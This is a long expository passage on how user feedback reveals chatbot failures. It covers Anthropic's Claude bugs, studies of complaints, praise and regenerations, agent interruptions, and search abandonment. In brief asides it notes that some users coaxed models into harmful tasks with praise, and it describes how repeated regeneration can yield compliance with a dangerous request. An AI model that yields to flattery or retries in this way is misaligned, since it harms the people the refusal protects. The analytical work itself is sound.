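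The first bug appeared on August 5. It sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

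The other two bugs began on August 25 and 26 and affected Claude on Google's TPU chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The other was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips. It sometimes removed the most probable word from the list of candidates from which the model chooses its next word.

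Users had started to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The invented chatbot from the previous section, with its 2,900 flags per million responses, shows why. Suppose that 0.8 percent of its requests went to the wrong servers and each one produced a failure. Flags would rise by 5 percent, to about 3,040, which is less than twice the typical chance difference between two months. If 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, flags would nearly double. Changes in real users' moods add further variation, so a small bug would be even harder to see than this calculation suggests.

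The complaints were also confusing because each bug produced different symptoms, on different models and at different rates. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period, while others noticed nothing. Two users could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same model in the same week.

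Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only whether the final code works will miss an error that the model made and then fixed, but a user watching it work would see it. The company's privacy rules also slowed the search by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges that people were complaining about. A thumbs-down was useful mainly because it gave engineers a conversation they could read.

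Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no reliable way to connect online reports with recent changes to its systems, and nobody immediately suspected the routine traffic change. Engineers reversed the change that caused the stray characters on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4. The compiler bug was harder to find. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They eventually traced it to an August 26 rewrite of the word-selection code, which had removed an older workaround that was hiding the fault. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the rewrite there as a precaution. Anthropic thanked users in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

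The users were therefore right that answers had got worse, but, on Anthropic's account, those who suspected throttling were wrong about the cause. The case also suggests that Anthropic's testing was inadequate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). Better tests might have caught the bugs before any user did. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

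The same thing happened again within a few months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in its programming tool. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which left it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it told the model to keep its messages short, and the model's code got worse. Anthropic again had trouble separating the early reports from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the March 26 bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

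User feedback had also helped cause the first of these changes. People had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze, and that it used too many tokens, the units of text that count towards a customer's usage limit. Anthropic responded by making Claude reason less, and users then complained that it seemed less intelligent. The company restored the old setting on April 7. Both sets of complaints were accurate, but the company couldn't learn from either how much speed users would give up for better answers.

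Some users had separately reported that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the March 26 bug caused this as well, because discarding the reasoning also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. Sending quality complaints to one team and usage complaints to another would have split the evidence for a single fault. Anthropic gave most of the credit for the fixes to people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

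Some waves of complaints have not led to the discovery of a bug. In August 2024, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. Anthropic's Alex Albert replied, in a comment recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company had not changed the model or the system that runs it. The complaints may have been mistaken, since people's expectations rise as they get used to a product, and a few striking posts can lead others to look for faults. But Anthropic's tests also found nothing at first in 2025 and 2026, when the complaints were right, so finding nothing in a first check is only weak evidence that users are wrong.

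## Corrections, rephrasings and praise within the conversation

Users who never click the thumbs buttons often react to an answer in their next message because they want a better one. Typing a correction takes a few seconds and may get the problem fixed immediately. Engineers can also learn from the correction what was wrong. But these messages are mixed in with ordinary conversation, so someone first has to decide which ones are about the quality of the answer.

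### Five kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort the feedback users give during a conversation into five kinds, four negative and one positive. Any of the five can mislead a reader about whether the model failed. They count a message only if it refers to the chatbot's last response, and they look for explicit wording, so they miss users who are disappointed but don't say so.

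| Kind of message | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | The request was ambiguous and the chatbot chose a reasonable meaning. |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | The user asked for a pasta recipe, got one, and only then wanted it vegan. |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | The answer is right and the user is mistaken, as with 0.999… and 1. |
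| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The answer is right, but it concerns a drug dose and the user is being careful. |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | The answer is wrong and the user hasn't noticed, or is just polite. |

Rephrasing is hard to recognise out of context. The user makes the same request in different words without mentioning the previous answer, so anyone who reads only the latest message will take it for a new question.

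Requests for clarification fall between complaint and praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class them as negative because the user expected detail that the answer lacked, but say such a request also suggests the answer was on the right track. They expect these requests to become more common as models improve. If they are right, a team that counts clarifications as complaints could see its complaint count rise while its chatbot gets better.

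The scheme is based on an older one that had another category, for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped that category because nobody can recognise such a message without already knowing that the response contained an error. A count based on the five remaining categories therefore leaves out errors that users ignore.

### Finding the feedback

To see how common each kind is, one of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. These 77 had 101 pieces of feedback in total: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction and 9 cases of praise. In 31 of the 101, the user said outright that the chatbot had made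 a mistake.

A second person labelled some of the same conversations. The two labellers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agreed. When both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79 percent of the time.

A language model, Mixtral, did much worse when the researchers gave it the five definitions and asked it to find the feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43 percent) matched the human labels, and so found a little over half of the 101 pieces. Some of its mistakes are debatable. One user told a chatbot that they were interested in how it worked, got a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, but the human reader considered it a new question. When the researchers removed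 the definitions and asked for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched. Many were the user's original request. Its confidence ratings did not help either, because it gave the top score to more than 96 percent of its findings.

These figures measure how well a program finds feedback, not how well feedback identifies model failures. The two sources of error compound. If 43 percent of flagged messages are real complaints, and a hypothetical 70 percent of real complaints are justified, then about 30 of every 100 flagged messages are justified complaints.

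The program extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the whole collection, with roughly fifteen negative ones for every positive one. This ratio is a poor measure of how often the models failed because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, correcting a chatbot helps users get what they want, while thanking it doesn't.

Users' readiness to complain may also have changed over time. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. The newer sample contains about 41 negative pieces per 100 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of better models and talk to them more naturally. The two samples come from different settings, so there may be other reasons, but the older one shows that users can make few complaints even when there are many errors. If users do object to a larger share of errors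 as models improve, comparing complaint counts across several years will make the newer model look worse than it is.

### What comes before a complaint or a thank-you

Liu and colleagues labelled a smaller set more thoroughly, marking every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. People mostly use the LMSYS site to test and compare models. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the right to publish the logs, and its conversations are closer to everyday use. Two annotators read about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaints, and 0.60 on the exact kind of feedback.

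They then tested GPT-4o-mini as a detector on these conversations. Of the messages it flagged, 61 percent contained feedback. Flagging messages at random would have given a higher precision, because 67 percent of all the messages in the test contained feedback, according to the published breakdown of the results. The detector flagged 36 percent of the messages with feedback and 47 percent of those without, so a rise in flags would have been a sign of less feedback.

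The detector did slightly better in another test, where it had to tell complaints from praise and neutral messages. It found 58 percent of the complaints, but only 30 percent of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. The two tests are hard to reconcile, because the scores in the second are only possible if about a quarter of the messages contained feedback, while a count by turn in the same paper gives 271 of 327. Whichever share is right, a company could not use a detector like this to track complaints from month to month.

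The detector's weakness also affects the larger analysis Liu and colleagues used it for. To find out whether complaints have causes other than a poor answer, they looked first at refusals. These made up about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS and under 1 percent in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than before other messages. They conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers. But suppose that real complaints follow a refusal 5 percent of the time and other messages do so 2 percent of the time. If only 30 percent of the supposed complaints are real, refusals will precede 2.9 percent of that group, against about 2.8 percent of a random sample. That difference is too small to detect with 1,000 responses in each group.

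They also scored users' requests on seven qualities, such as specificity. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Some of those complaints may therefore come from people who had not explained what they wanted. In WildChat, the two averages were almost the same.

Praise varied even more between the two groups of users. In WildChat, the requests that preceded praise had the highest average quality, which is consistent with users thanking the model for handling a demanding task well. In LMSYS, they had the lowest, 0.18, and many came from the users whom Liu and colleagues found coaxing models into harmful tasks with praise. In both collections, an automatic scorer rated the requests that led to praise slightly more toxic than average, since users often praised the model for complying with improper requests.

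Praised responses seem to be better than average, but not by much, judging by an experiment in the 2024 paper. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on about 8,000 responses that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 78 percent of comparisons, compared with 75 percent when the model was trained on the same number of randomly chosen responses. With two other automatic judges, the praised responses had an advantage of 4 and 6 percentage points over the random ones.

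### Complaints about planted errors

It is hard to tell whether a complaint in a real conversation was justified, because someone has to judge the response first. In 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors. They took 500 difficult requests, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed to be sound. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a plausible wrong one, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts lost its final condition, so that it would delete every account. Human checkers read 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92 percent were invalid.

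Gemini also wrote the complaints, in the short, slightly lazy style of someone typing on a phone. The researchers then asked models to improve each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without. A large model, again Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 95.6 percent of the errors with the complaint and 86.3 percent without it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired about 80 percent with the complaint and less than half without it.

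These complaints included the correct solution, but the researchers also tried vaguer ones on part of the data. For the large model, a complaint that contained the fix raised the repair rate by about 9 points, while a bare "Wrong" or "Nope", the nearest equivalent of a thumbs-down, raised it by only about 3. When the error was a swapped cause and effect, the bare complaint lowered the rate from 84.8 to 79.6 percent, though that is a difference of about five answers. A complaint that doesn't identify the error may lead a model to change the wrong part of its answer.

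Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations. All of them came from the 47.9 percent that a model had judged useful to anyone asking the same question. The user's comment raised the large model's success rate from 70 to 89 percent and the small model's from 26 to 53 percent.

The results on real data are weaker evidence than they look. A planted error is a known fault to repair, but for real complaints a model judge decided whether the revision had addressed the user's comment. This favored the revision written with the comment in view, even if the user was wrong. The researchers call this measure an approximation. When they checked it by hand, kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real complaints, which is not far above chance.

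### The blind spot of model judges

In another part of the same study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better of two revisions of an answer, one made with the user's complaint and one made without it. The judge did not see the complaint. On the real data, it preferred the large model's revision made without the complaint in 55 percent of cases and the one made with it in 33 percent, and called the rest ties.

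That isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the problem and one may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore picked out the decisive cases, in which only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue.

| Decisive cases | Number | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
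| Real complaints, large model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, small model | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge could recognise the errors when they were the only difference between two answers, choosing the original over its spoiled version at least 96 percent of the time. But two revisions differ in many places at once. Revisions made with a complaint contained more changes of substance, while those made without one contained more changes of tone, length and layout, which the judge seems to have favoured.

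Judges also had more trouble with errors that they could not have repaired alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose the repaired answer in 87.7 percent of cases when it had been able to repair the planted error itself without the complaint, but in only 72.2 percent when it had needed the complaint to do so.

The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. They depend on cases where one automatic verdict was favourable and the other was not, and the hand check of such verdicts on real data gave a kappa of only 0.24. Some of the "repaired" answers to real complaints were probably no better than their rivals, so the judge was not wrong to reject them. The 54.6 percent for the large model's planted errors is more reliable, but it is still a poor result for a choice between a faulty answer and a repaired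 one.

The blind spot matters because companies receive so many complaints that they may want to use a model to judge which are justified. Without help, the model will tend to reject complaints that rely on information the user had and it lacked. These are some of the most valuable complaints a company receives, and rejecting them makes users look less reliable than they are. Showing the model the user's comment should help, but it may then accept mistaken complaints. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, since every complaint about a planted error was written to be correct.

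### What the two papers dispute

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper partly as a reply to Liu and colleagues, who had called user feedback a noisy learning signal. Liu's team had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn complaints, once from the request alone and once with the user's complaint included. A reward model, which is trained to score responses, then compared the two answers. When the reward model was given the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in 48 percent of cases in LMSYS and 44 percent in WildChat. When it was given only the original request, it preferred that answer in 19 and 9 percent of cases.

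Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the scorer was at fault and the feedback was good. Their results with planted errors make this plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. A scorer given only a request for a pasta recipe should rate an ordinary recipe above a vegan one, even if the user later mentions being vegan. The 2026 study removed such personal comments before testing. Liu and colleagues kept them, so part of the noise they measured comes from these comments.

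The results on training show a similar gap. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on 20,000 new answers at a time and compared answers that used complaints with answers to random requests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained with complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they scored lower in all four, and in the worst case fell from 56.2 to 31.8. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Another model graded both tests, so its blind spot could have contributed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they trained no models to check.

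Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints reveal a model's weak spots. If they do, training on good new answers to the requests that drew complaints should help more than training on good answers to random requests, even without the text of the complaints. In the published scores, it helped more in two of four comparisons on MT-Bench and in none on WildBench. This is some evidence against using complaints to locate failures, although the detector also flagged many neutral messages as complaints, which would have reduced any difference.

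Despite their disagreements, both teams find that negative messages far outnumber praise, and both accept that a comment often contains information a model can use. Neither measured the precision or recall of complaints as a signal of failure. In the planted-error experiment, every answer was faulty and every complaint was justified, so there were no false alarms to count and no users who failed to notice. Liu and colleagues labelled what users wrote but did not independently judge whether the responses had failed.

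### Guessing satisfaction from the next message

The same kind of evidence can also make chatbots look much better. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, 1.5 million in all according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explains in his newsletter forklightning that GPT-5 classified each message by topic, purpose and user satisfaction, with up to ten earlier messages as context. It rated satisfaction by labelling the interaction good, bad or unknown based on the user's follow-up message, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

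Don-Yehiya's team had found about fifteen negative messages for every positive one. ChatGPT is a different product from the models in LMSYS and better than most of them, but much of the gap must come from the definitions. The team's five-part scheme requires explicit words and treats every rephrasing and request for clarification as negative. GPT-5 instead estimated how satisfied the user was, and could label a message unknown. A company could honestly report either ratio, but neither measures how often a model fails.

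The ratio also varied by topic. It was about seven to one for self-expression, which includes talk about feelings and relationships, and about two to one for technical help and for multimedia, such as generated images. ChatGPT may be worse at technical work, but users also notice crashing code more easily than bad advice about a friendship.

The same problem affects another comparison in the study. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes a passage that reports consistently higher satisfaction with "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice. The obvious contrast is with "Doing" messages, in which they want the chatbot to produce something, such as a letter or a program. Users can check a letter or a program more easily than the answer to a question.

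A change in topics probably explains little of the rise in satisfaction. According to forklightning, technical help made up 5 percent of messages at the end of the period, down from nearly 12 percent a year earlier. If the other topics averaged 4.5 good interactions to one bad, that drop would raise the share of good interactions by only about one percentage point, and the growth of multimedia would have lowered it. Users may have received better answers or come to like the chatbot's manner more, but the labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

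People who read the same conversations hardly agreed on these labels. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the researchers checked their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations. Agreement between the human annotators had a kappa of 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for interaction quality.

They could have agreed about most conversations and still had a kappa this low. Suppose two people each label 100 interactions, and each calls 90 good and 10 bad. By chance alone they would agree on about 82. If they agree on 84, kappa is 0.11, and of the 18 interactions that at least one of them called bad, they agree on only 2. People can therefore agree on most interactions but disagree almost completely about which ones are bad, and those are the ones a team looking for failures needs. Comparing GPT-5's labels with thumbs ratings would not settle who was right, since a thumbs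 rating is another reaction from the same user.

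## Regenerated answers, interruptions and abandoned conversations

Users ask for new answers, interrupt chatbots and leave conversations after failures, but they also do so for unrelated reasons. Engineers can sometimes work out the cause from what happened just before and what the user did next.

### Regenerated answers

Many chatbots have a button that produces another reply to the same request. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines the retry rate as the share of replies that users regenerate at least once. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues studied Chai, an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They assumed that a regenerated reply was unsatisfactory and that every other reply was reasonable.

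To see whether such labels were useful, the researchers trained three small models to score replies. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and one whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. For thirty days, separate groups of new users chatted with a version that used one of these models or a version that used none. The table shows the changes relative to the version with no scoring model.

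| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The labels were informative, since more users came back when the chatbot avoided the kind of reply that people regenerate. But the retry rate was a poor predictor of retention. It fell by about 8 percent in all three versions, while the gain in retention ranged from 12 to 30 percent, with a margin of about 4.5 points on each figure. The experiment did not measure whether replies were true, though this matters little when the chatbot is playing a fictional character.

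On such an app, people may also regenerate a good reply to see where else the story could go. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a similar case with typed requests, in which a user asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more again. The paper labels the last message a "re-attempt without feedback". It gives the same label to a message in which another user repeated a request and added only the word "Best". That user probably wanted a better answer, but the user asking for themes may have liked the first forty.

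Comparing the versions helps to separate the explanations.

| Reason for regenerating | How the versions differ | What the user is likely to do next |
|---|---|---|
| An error | A fact, a figure or a line of code changes | Continue from the corrected version, or try again if the error remains |
| A wish for variety | The ideas or wording change, and both versions fit the request | Look through several versions and perhaps go back to an early one |
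| A refusal | One version declines and a later one complies | Stop regenerating as soon as a version complies |
| A technical fault | One version is empty, cut off or garbled | Accept the first complete version |

The version a user keeps is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. If the product shows the newest version by default, a user can continue from it without deciding that it is better than an older one. Chatbots also vary their wording at random, so two versions will differ even when both are sound. If they contradict each other on a fact, at least one must be wrong, but the user's choice doesn't establish which.

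Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, and a user who believes the wrong answer keeps regenerating until that answer appears. If the versions are independent, 41 percent of such users will get the wrong answer within five versions. The log will then contain correct answers the user rejected and a false one the user kept. The same calculation applies to a model that correctly refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten.

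Technical faults can also be hard to recognise. In the misrouting bug that affected Claude in 2025, a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so regenerating a bad answer could easily have produced another. An analyst would have needed the server's records to tell this fault from a weakness in the model.

### Interrupting an agent

Interruptions matter most with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like edit files or run commands, and may take many steps on a single instruction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people stop Claude Code while it is working. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Claude is unlikely to make nearly twice as many errors for more experienced users, so an interruption probably doesn't always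 mean that it made one.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Newer users let it act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Without these requests, users can't refuse a bad action beforehand, so they have to watch Claude and press stop.

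A change in how users supervise Claude could explain the whole difference. Suppose Claude goes wrong in 15 percent of turns for everybody. If new users stop it in a third of those turns and experienced users in three fifths, the interruption rates would be 5 and 9 percent.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, but one turn can include many requests. If a turn has five requests and users have a 3 percent chance of refusing each, they would refuse at least one in 14 percent of such turns. Refusals could therefore be common enough for interruptions to replace some of them as people gain experience.

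Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input, and interruptions became more common as tasks became more complex. People who reach hundreds of sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the tool have left. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The intervention rate can therefore rise or fall as things improve.

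Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The commonest were these:

- to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent)
- because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent)
- because the user had received enough help to go on alone (7 percent)
- because the user wanted to take the next step personally (7 percent)
- to change the requirements (5 percent)

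The last three reasons, 19 percent of the total, need not involve any fault. The largest group includes both corrections of Claude's mistakes and facts the user had not given it. Even so, the labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, define every interruption as pushback against the agent's work. Developers' accounts partly support that definition. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, mainly when it strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction.

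*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from outside Anthropic. Open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. Objections after the agent had finished were about ten times as common, following roughly 46 percent of prompts. A count of interruptions would therefore miss most of the developers' objections.

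Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions that a language model had scored lowest for success. In many of them, the user had interrupted the agent and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful. This doesn't confirm that interruptions are a sign of failure, because the model scored what each session had achieved, and a session would also score low if the user stopped it because they had to leave.

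The user's next message is usually better evidence than the interruption itself, since "wrong file" suggests the agent made a mistake, while "actually, let's use a different database" suggests the user changed their mind. A long silence before the interruption suggests impatience, and undoing the agent's partial work suggests an objection to it. A team comparing interruption rates between two models would need users with similar experience, tasks and permission settings. Since August 14, 2026, for example, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used an automatic check by default instead of asking the user to approve each action, and this change alone could explain a rise in interruptions after that date.

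### Good abandonment in web search

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called an abandoned search good if the results page had met the user's need without a click or another search. Search engineers had long treated a search without a click as a failure, but Li, Huffman and Tokuda questioned this because Google had begun to show weather reports, exchange rates and telephone numbers on the results page.

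Researchers sampled Google searches from the United States, Japan and China that the user had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. The logs did not contain the users' reasons, so the researchers judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. They judged that it could, or possibly could, for 54.8 percent of abandoned searches on American phones and 31.8 percent on American computers, with the lowest figure, 19.0 percent, for computers in Japan. These figures are upper limits on the share of abandoned searches that the results page had answered. In the pages Google actually returned, an average of 70 percent of the answerable mobile searches and 56 percent of the answerable computer searches had clearly or possibly received an answer.

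*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) later used a survey and questions put to people as they abandoned a search to find out why they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one abandonment in five was unrelated to either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Classifying abandonments only as good or bad therefore leaves out people who left because something else intervened.

Others tried to detect good abandonment from behaviour. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, had 60 people look up simple facts, such as a sports score, on a phone and rate their satisfaction. Total time on the results page was not significantly related to satisfaction, since a long stay can mean reading or fruitless searching. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied. A program that combined many such measurements classified abandonments with 75 percent accuracy. The task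 is difficult for people too. The first two judges agreed 73 percent of the time when they saw the query, a picture of the page and the searches before and after. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) added the user's earlier abandoned searches to the evidence, and *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) used the path of the cursor.

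The problem has grown now that search engines write whole answers. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions. They considered 53.2 percent of 1,895 abandoned searches successful, and 6.5 percent of 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic.

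Their program for classifying abandoned searches had a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 45 percent for an older rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures recognised, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the Rogan-Gladen correction, 68 percent means that r − a, the program's recall minus its false alarm rate, is 0.36. That is high enough to estimate a failure rate from a large sample if recall and the false alarm rate hold steady, but too low to trust the program's classification of a single search.

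### How far the idea carries over to chat

As in search, a chatbot user who leaves without another word may have got what they needed. That lesson carries over easily, but search measures of abandonment are harder to apply to chatbots. A search can end in a click, another search or neither, and only the last counts as abandonment. Every chatbot conversation ends with the user sending nothing more, so a team that wants an abandonment rate has to decide which endings to count.

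In the simplest version of their labels, Irvine and colleagues marked the last reply in every conversation as unengaging because the user did not answer it. A person who chatted happily for an hour and then went to bed still produced a negative label. Such labels helped to train a more engaging chatbot, but they would be useless for counting bad replies. The same team found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, and delaying them by two seconds shortened conversations by 6 percent.

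A user's temperament also affects whether they leave early. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, users with impatient, sceptical or hurried styles left early in 27 to 32 percent of sessions, compared with 12 to 19 percent for users with more tolerant styles. The assistants also scored worse with the demanding users, which may explain some of the extra departures. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used a planning assistant that sometimes began the conversation itself. They left its last message unanswered in 32.4 percent of 336 conversations. When someone skipped a question, the researchers could not always tell whether the person had ignored it or the assistant had moved on too quickly.

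A user who leaves a conversation may have given up. Software engineers in *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) often abandoned ChatGPT after repeated failures or when further prompting seemed pointless. Others finished the task by hand without saying they had given up.

Potts and Sudhof call a conversation's abrupt, unexplained ending "the walkaway". It was the most frequent type of silent failure in their 100,000 conversations, and they suggest that failures often drive users to leave. Their follow-up test weakens that reading, because the walkaway remained one of the three most common types among the newer models' answers, which no user saw. At least in single-request conversations, the label seems to reflect the absence of a second message.

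Programs trained on search behaviour would also need new examples. Scrolling down a page of links may mean the user can't find an answer, while scrolling through a long chatbot reply may just mean they are reading it.

### Three users who leave after one answer

A chatbot log can show the same actions whether a user leaves satisfied, misled or annoyed. Suppose three people need a visa to change planes in a certain country and ask a chatbot whether they do. The first gets the right answer and leaves. The second reads that no visa is necessary and leaves equally content. The third gets six paragraphs about airport lounges before the right answer, and leaves without reaching it. In each case the log contains one question, one answer and no further action, although later events may distinguish the three.

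| Later event | Satisfied user | Misled user | Annoyed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question again | Unlikely, except to double-check | Unlikely until something goes wrong | Likely, but perhaps on another service |
| Returns the next day | Likely | Likely | Possible, out of habit or for lack of an alternative |
| Uses the answer | Applies for a visa | Travels without one | Does not use it |

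Asking again is the clearest sign of annoyance, if the company can see it. The time limit affects which repeat attempts are included. Li and colleagues used a limit of 24 hours, so someone who tried again after two days would count as having abandoned the first search.

Return visits are weaker evidence about a single answer. A person may come back because yesterday's answer was good, because it didn't work, or because an employer pays for the chatbot. Companies mostly use return visits to compare whole systems, as Irvine and colleagues did. Randomly assigning users to systems makes these comparisons reasonably fair, but they still don't identify which answers were bad.

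Return visits also respond slowly to changes in quality. Hwang and colleagues compared their measure of successful sessions with sessions per user in 12 experiments, chosen because sessions per user had changed significantly. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one. In the other four, the success measure showed no significant change. The researchers caution that agreement between the measures does not prove that either captures satisfaction. Across about 4,000 other experiments, the success measure changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user.

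Annoyed users don't use the answer, but satisfied and misled users both do, so use alone can't distinguish those two groups. In a study of programming, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the developers' saved work. The share was 65.0 percent when the agent wrote practically all the code and 55.9 percent when a person and the agent wrote it together. Yet an automatic scanner found that the code written practically all by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared work. Developers may have kept more of the less safe code because they checked it less.

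Much use also happens outside the log. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 programming sessions but had to leave out cases in which a developer silently rejected the agent's work or edited the code directly. Even after a developer had objected, the log showed a resolution in only 9 percent of cases. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) has sensible classification rules for such gaps. A purchase counts only if the user reports it, and a conversation with no explicit decision is classed as "not observed" rather than as a decision against buying.

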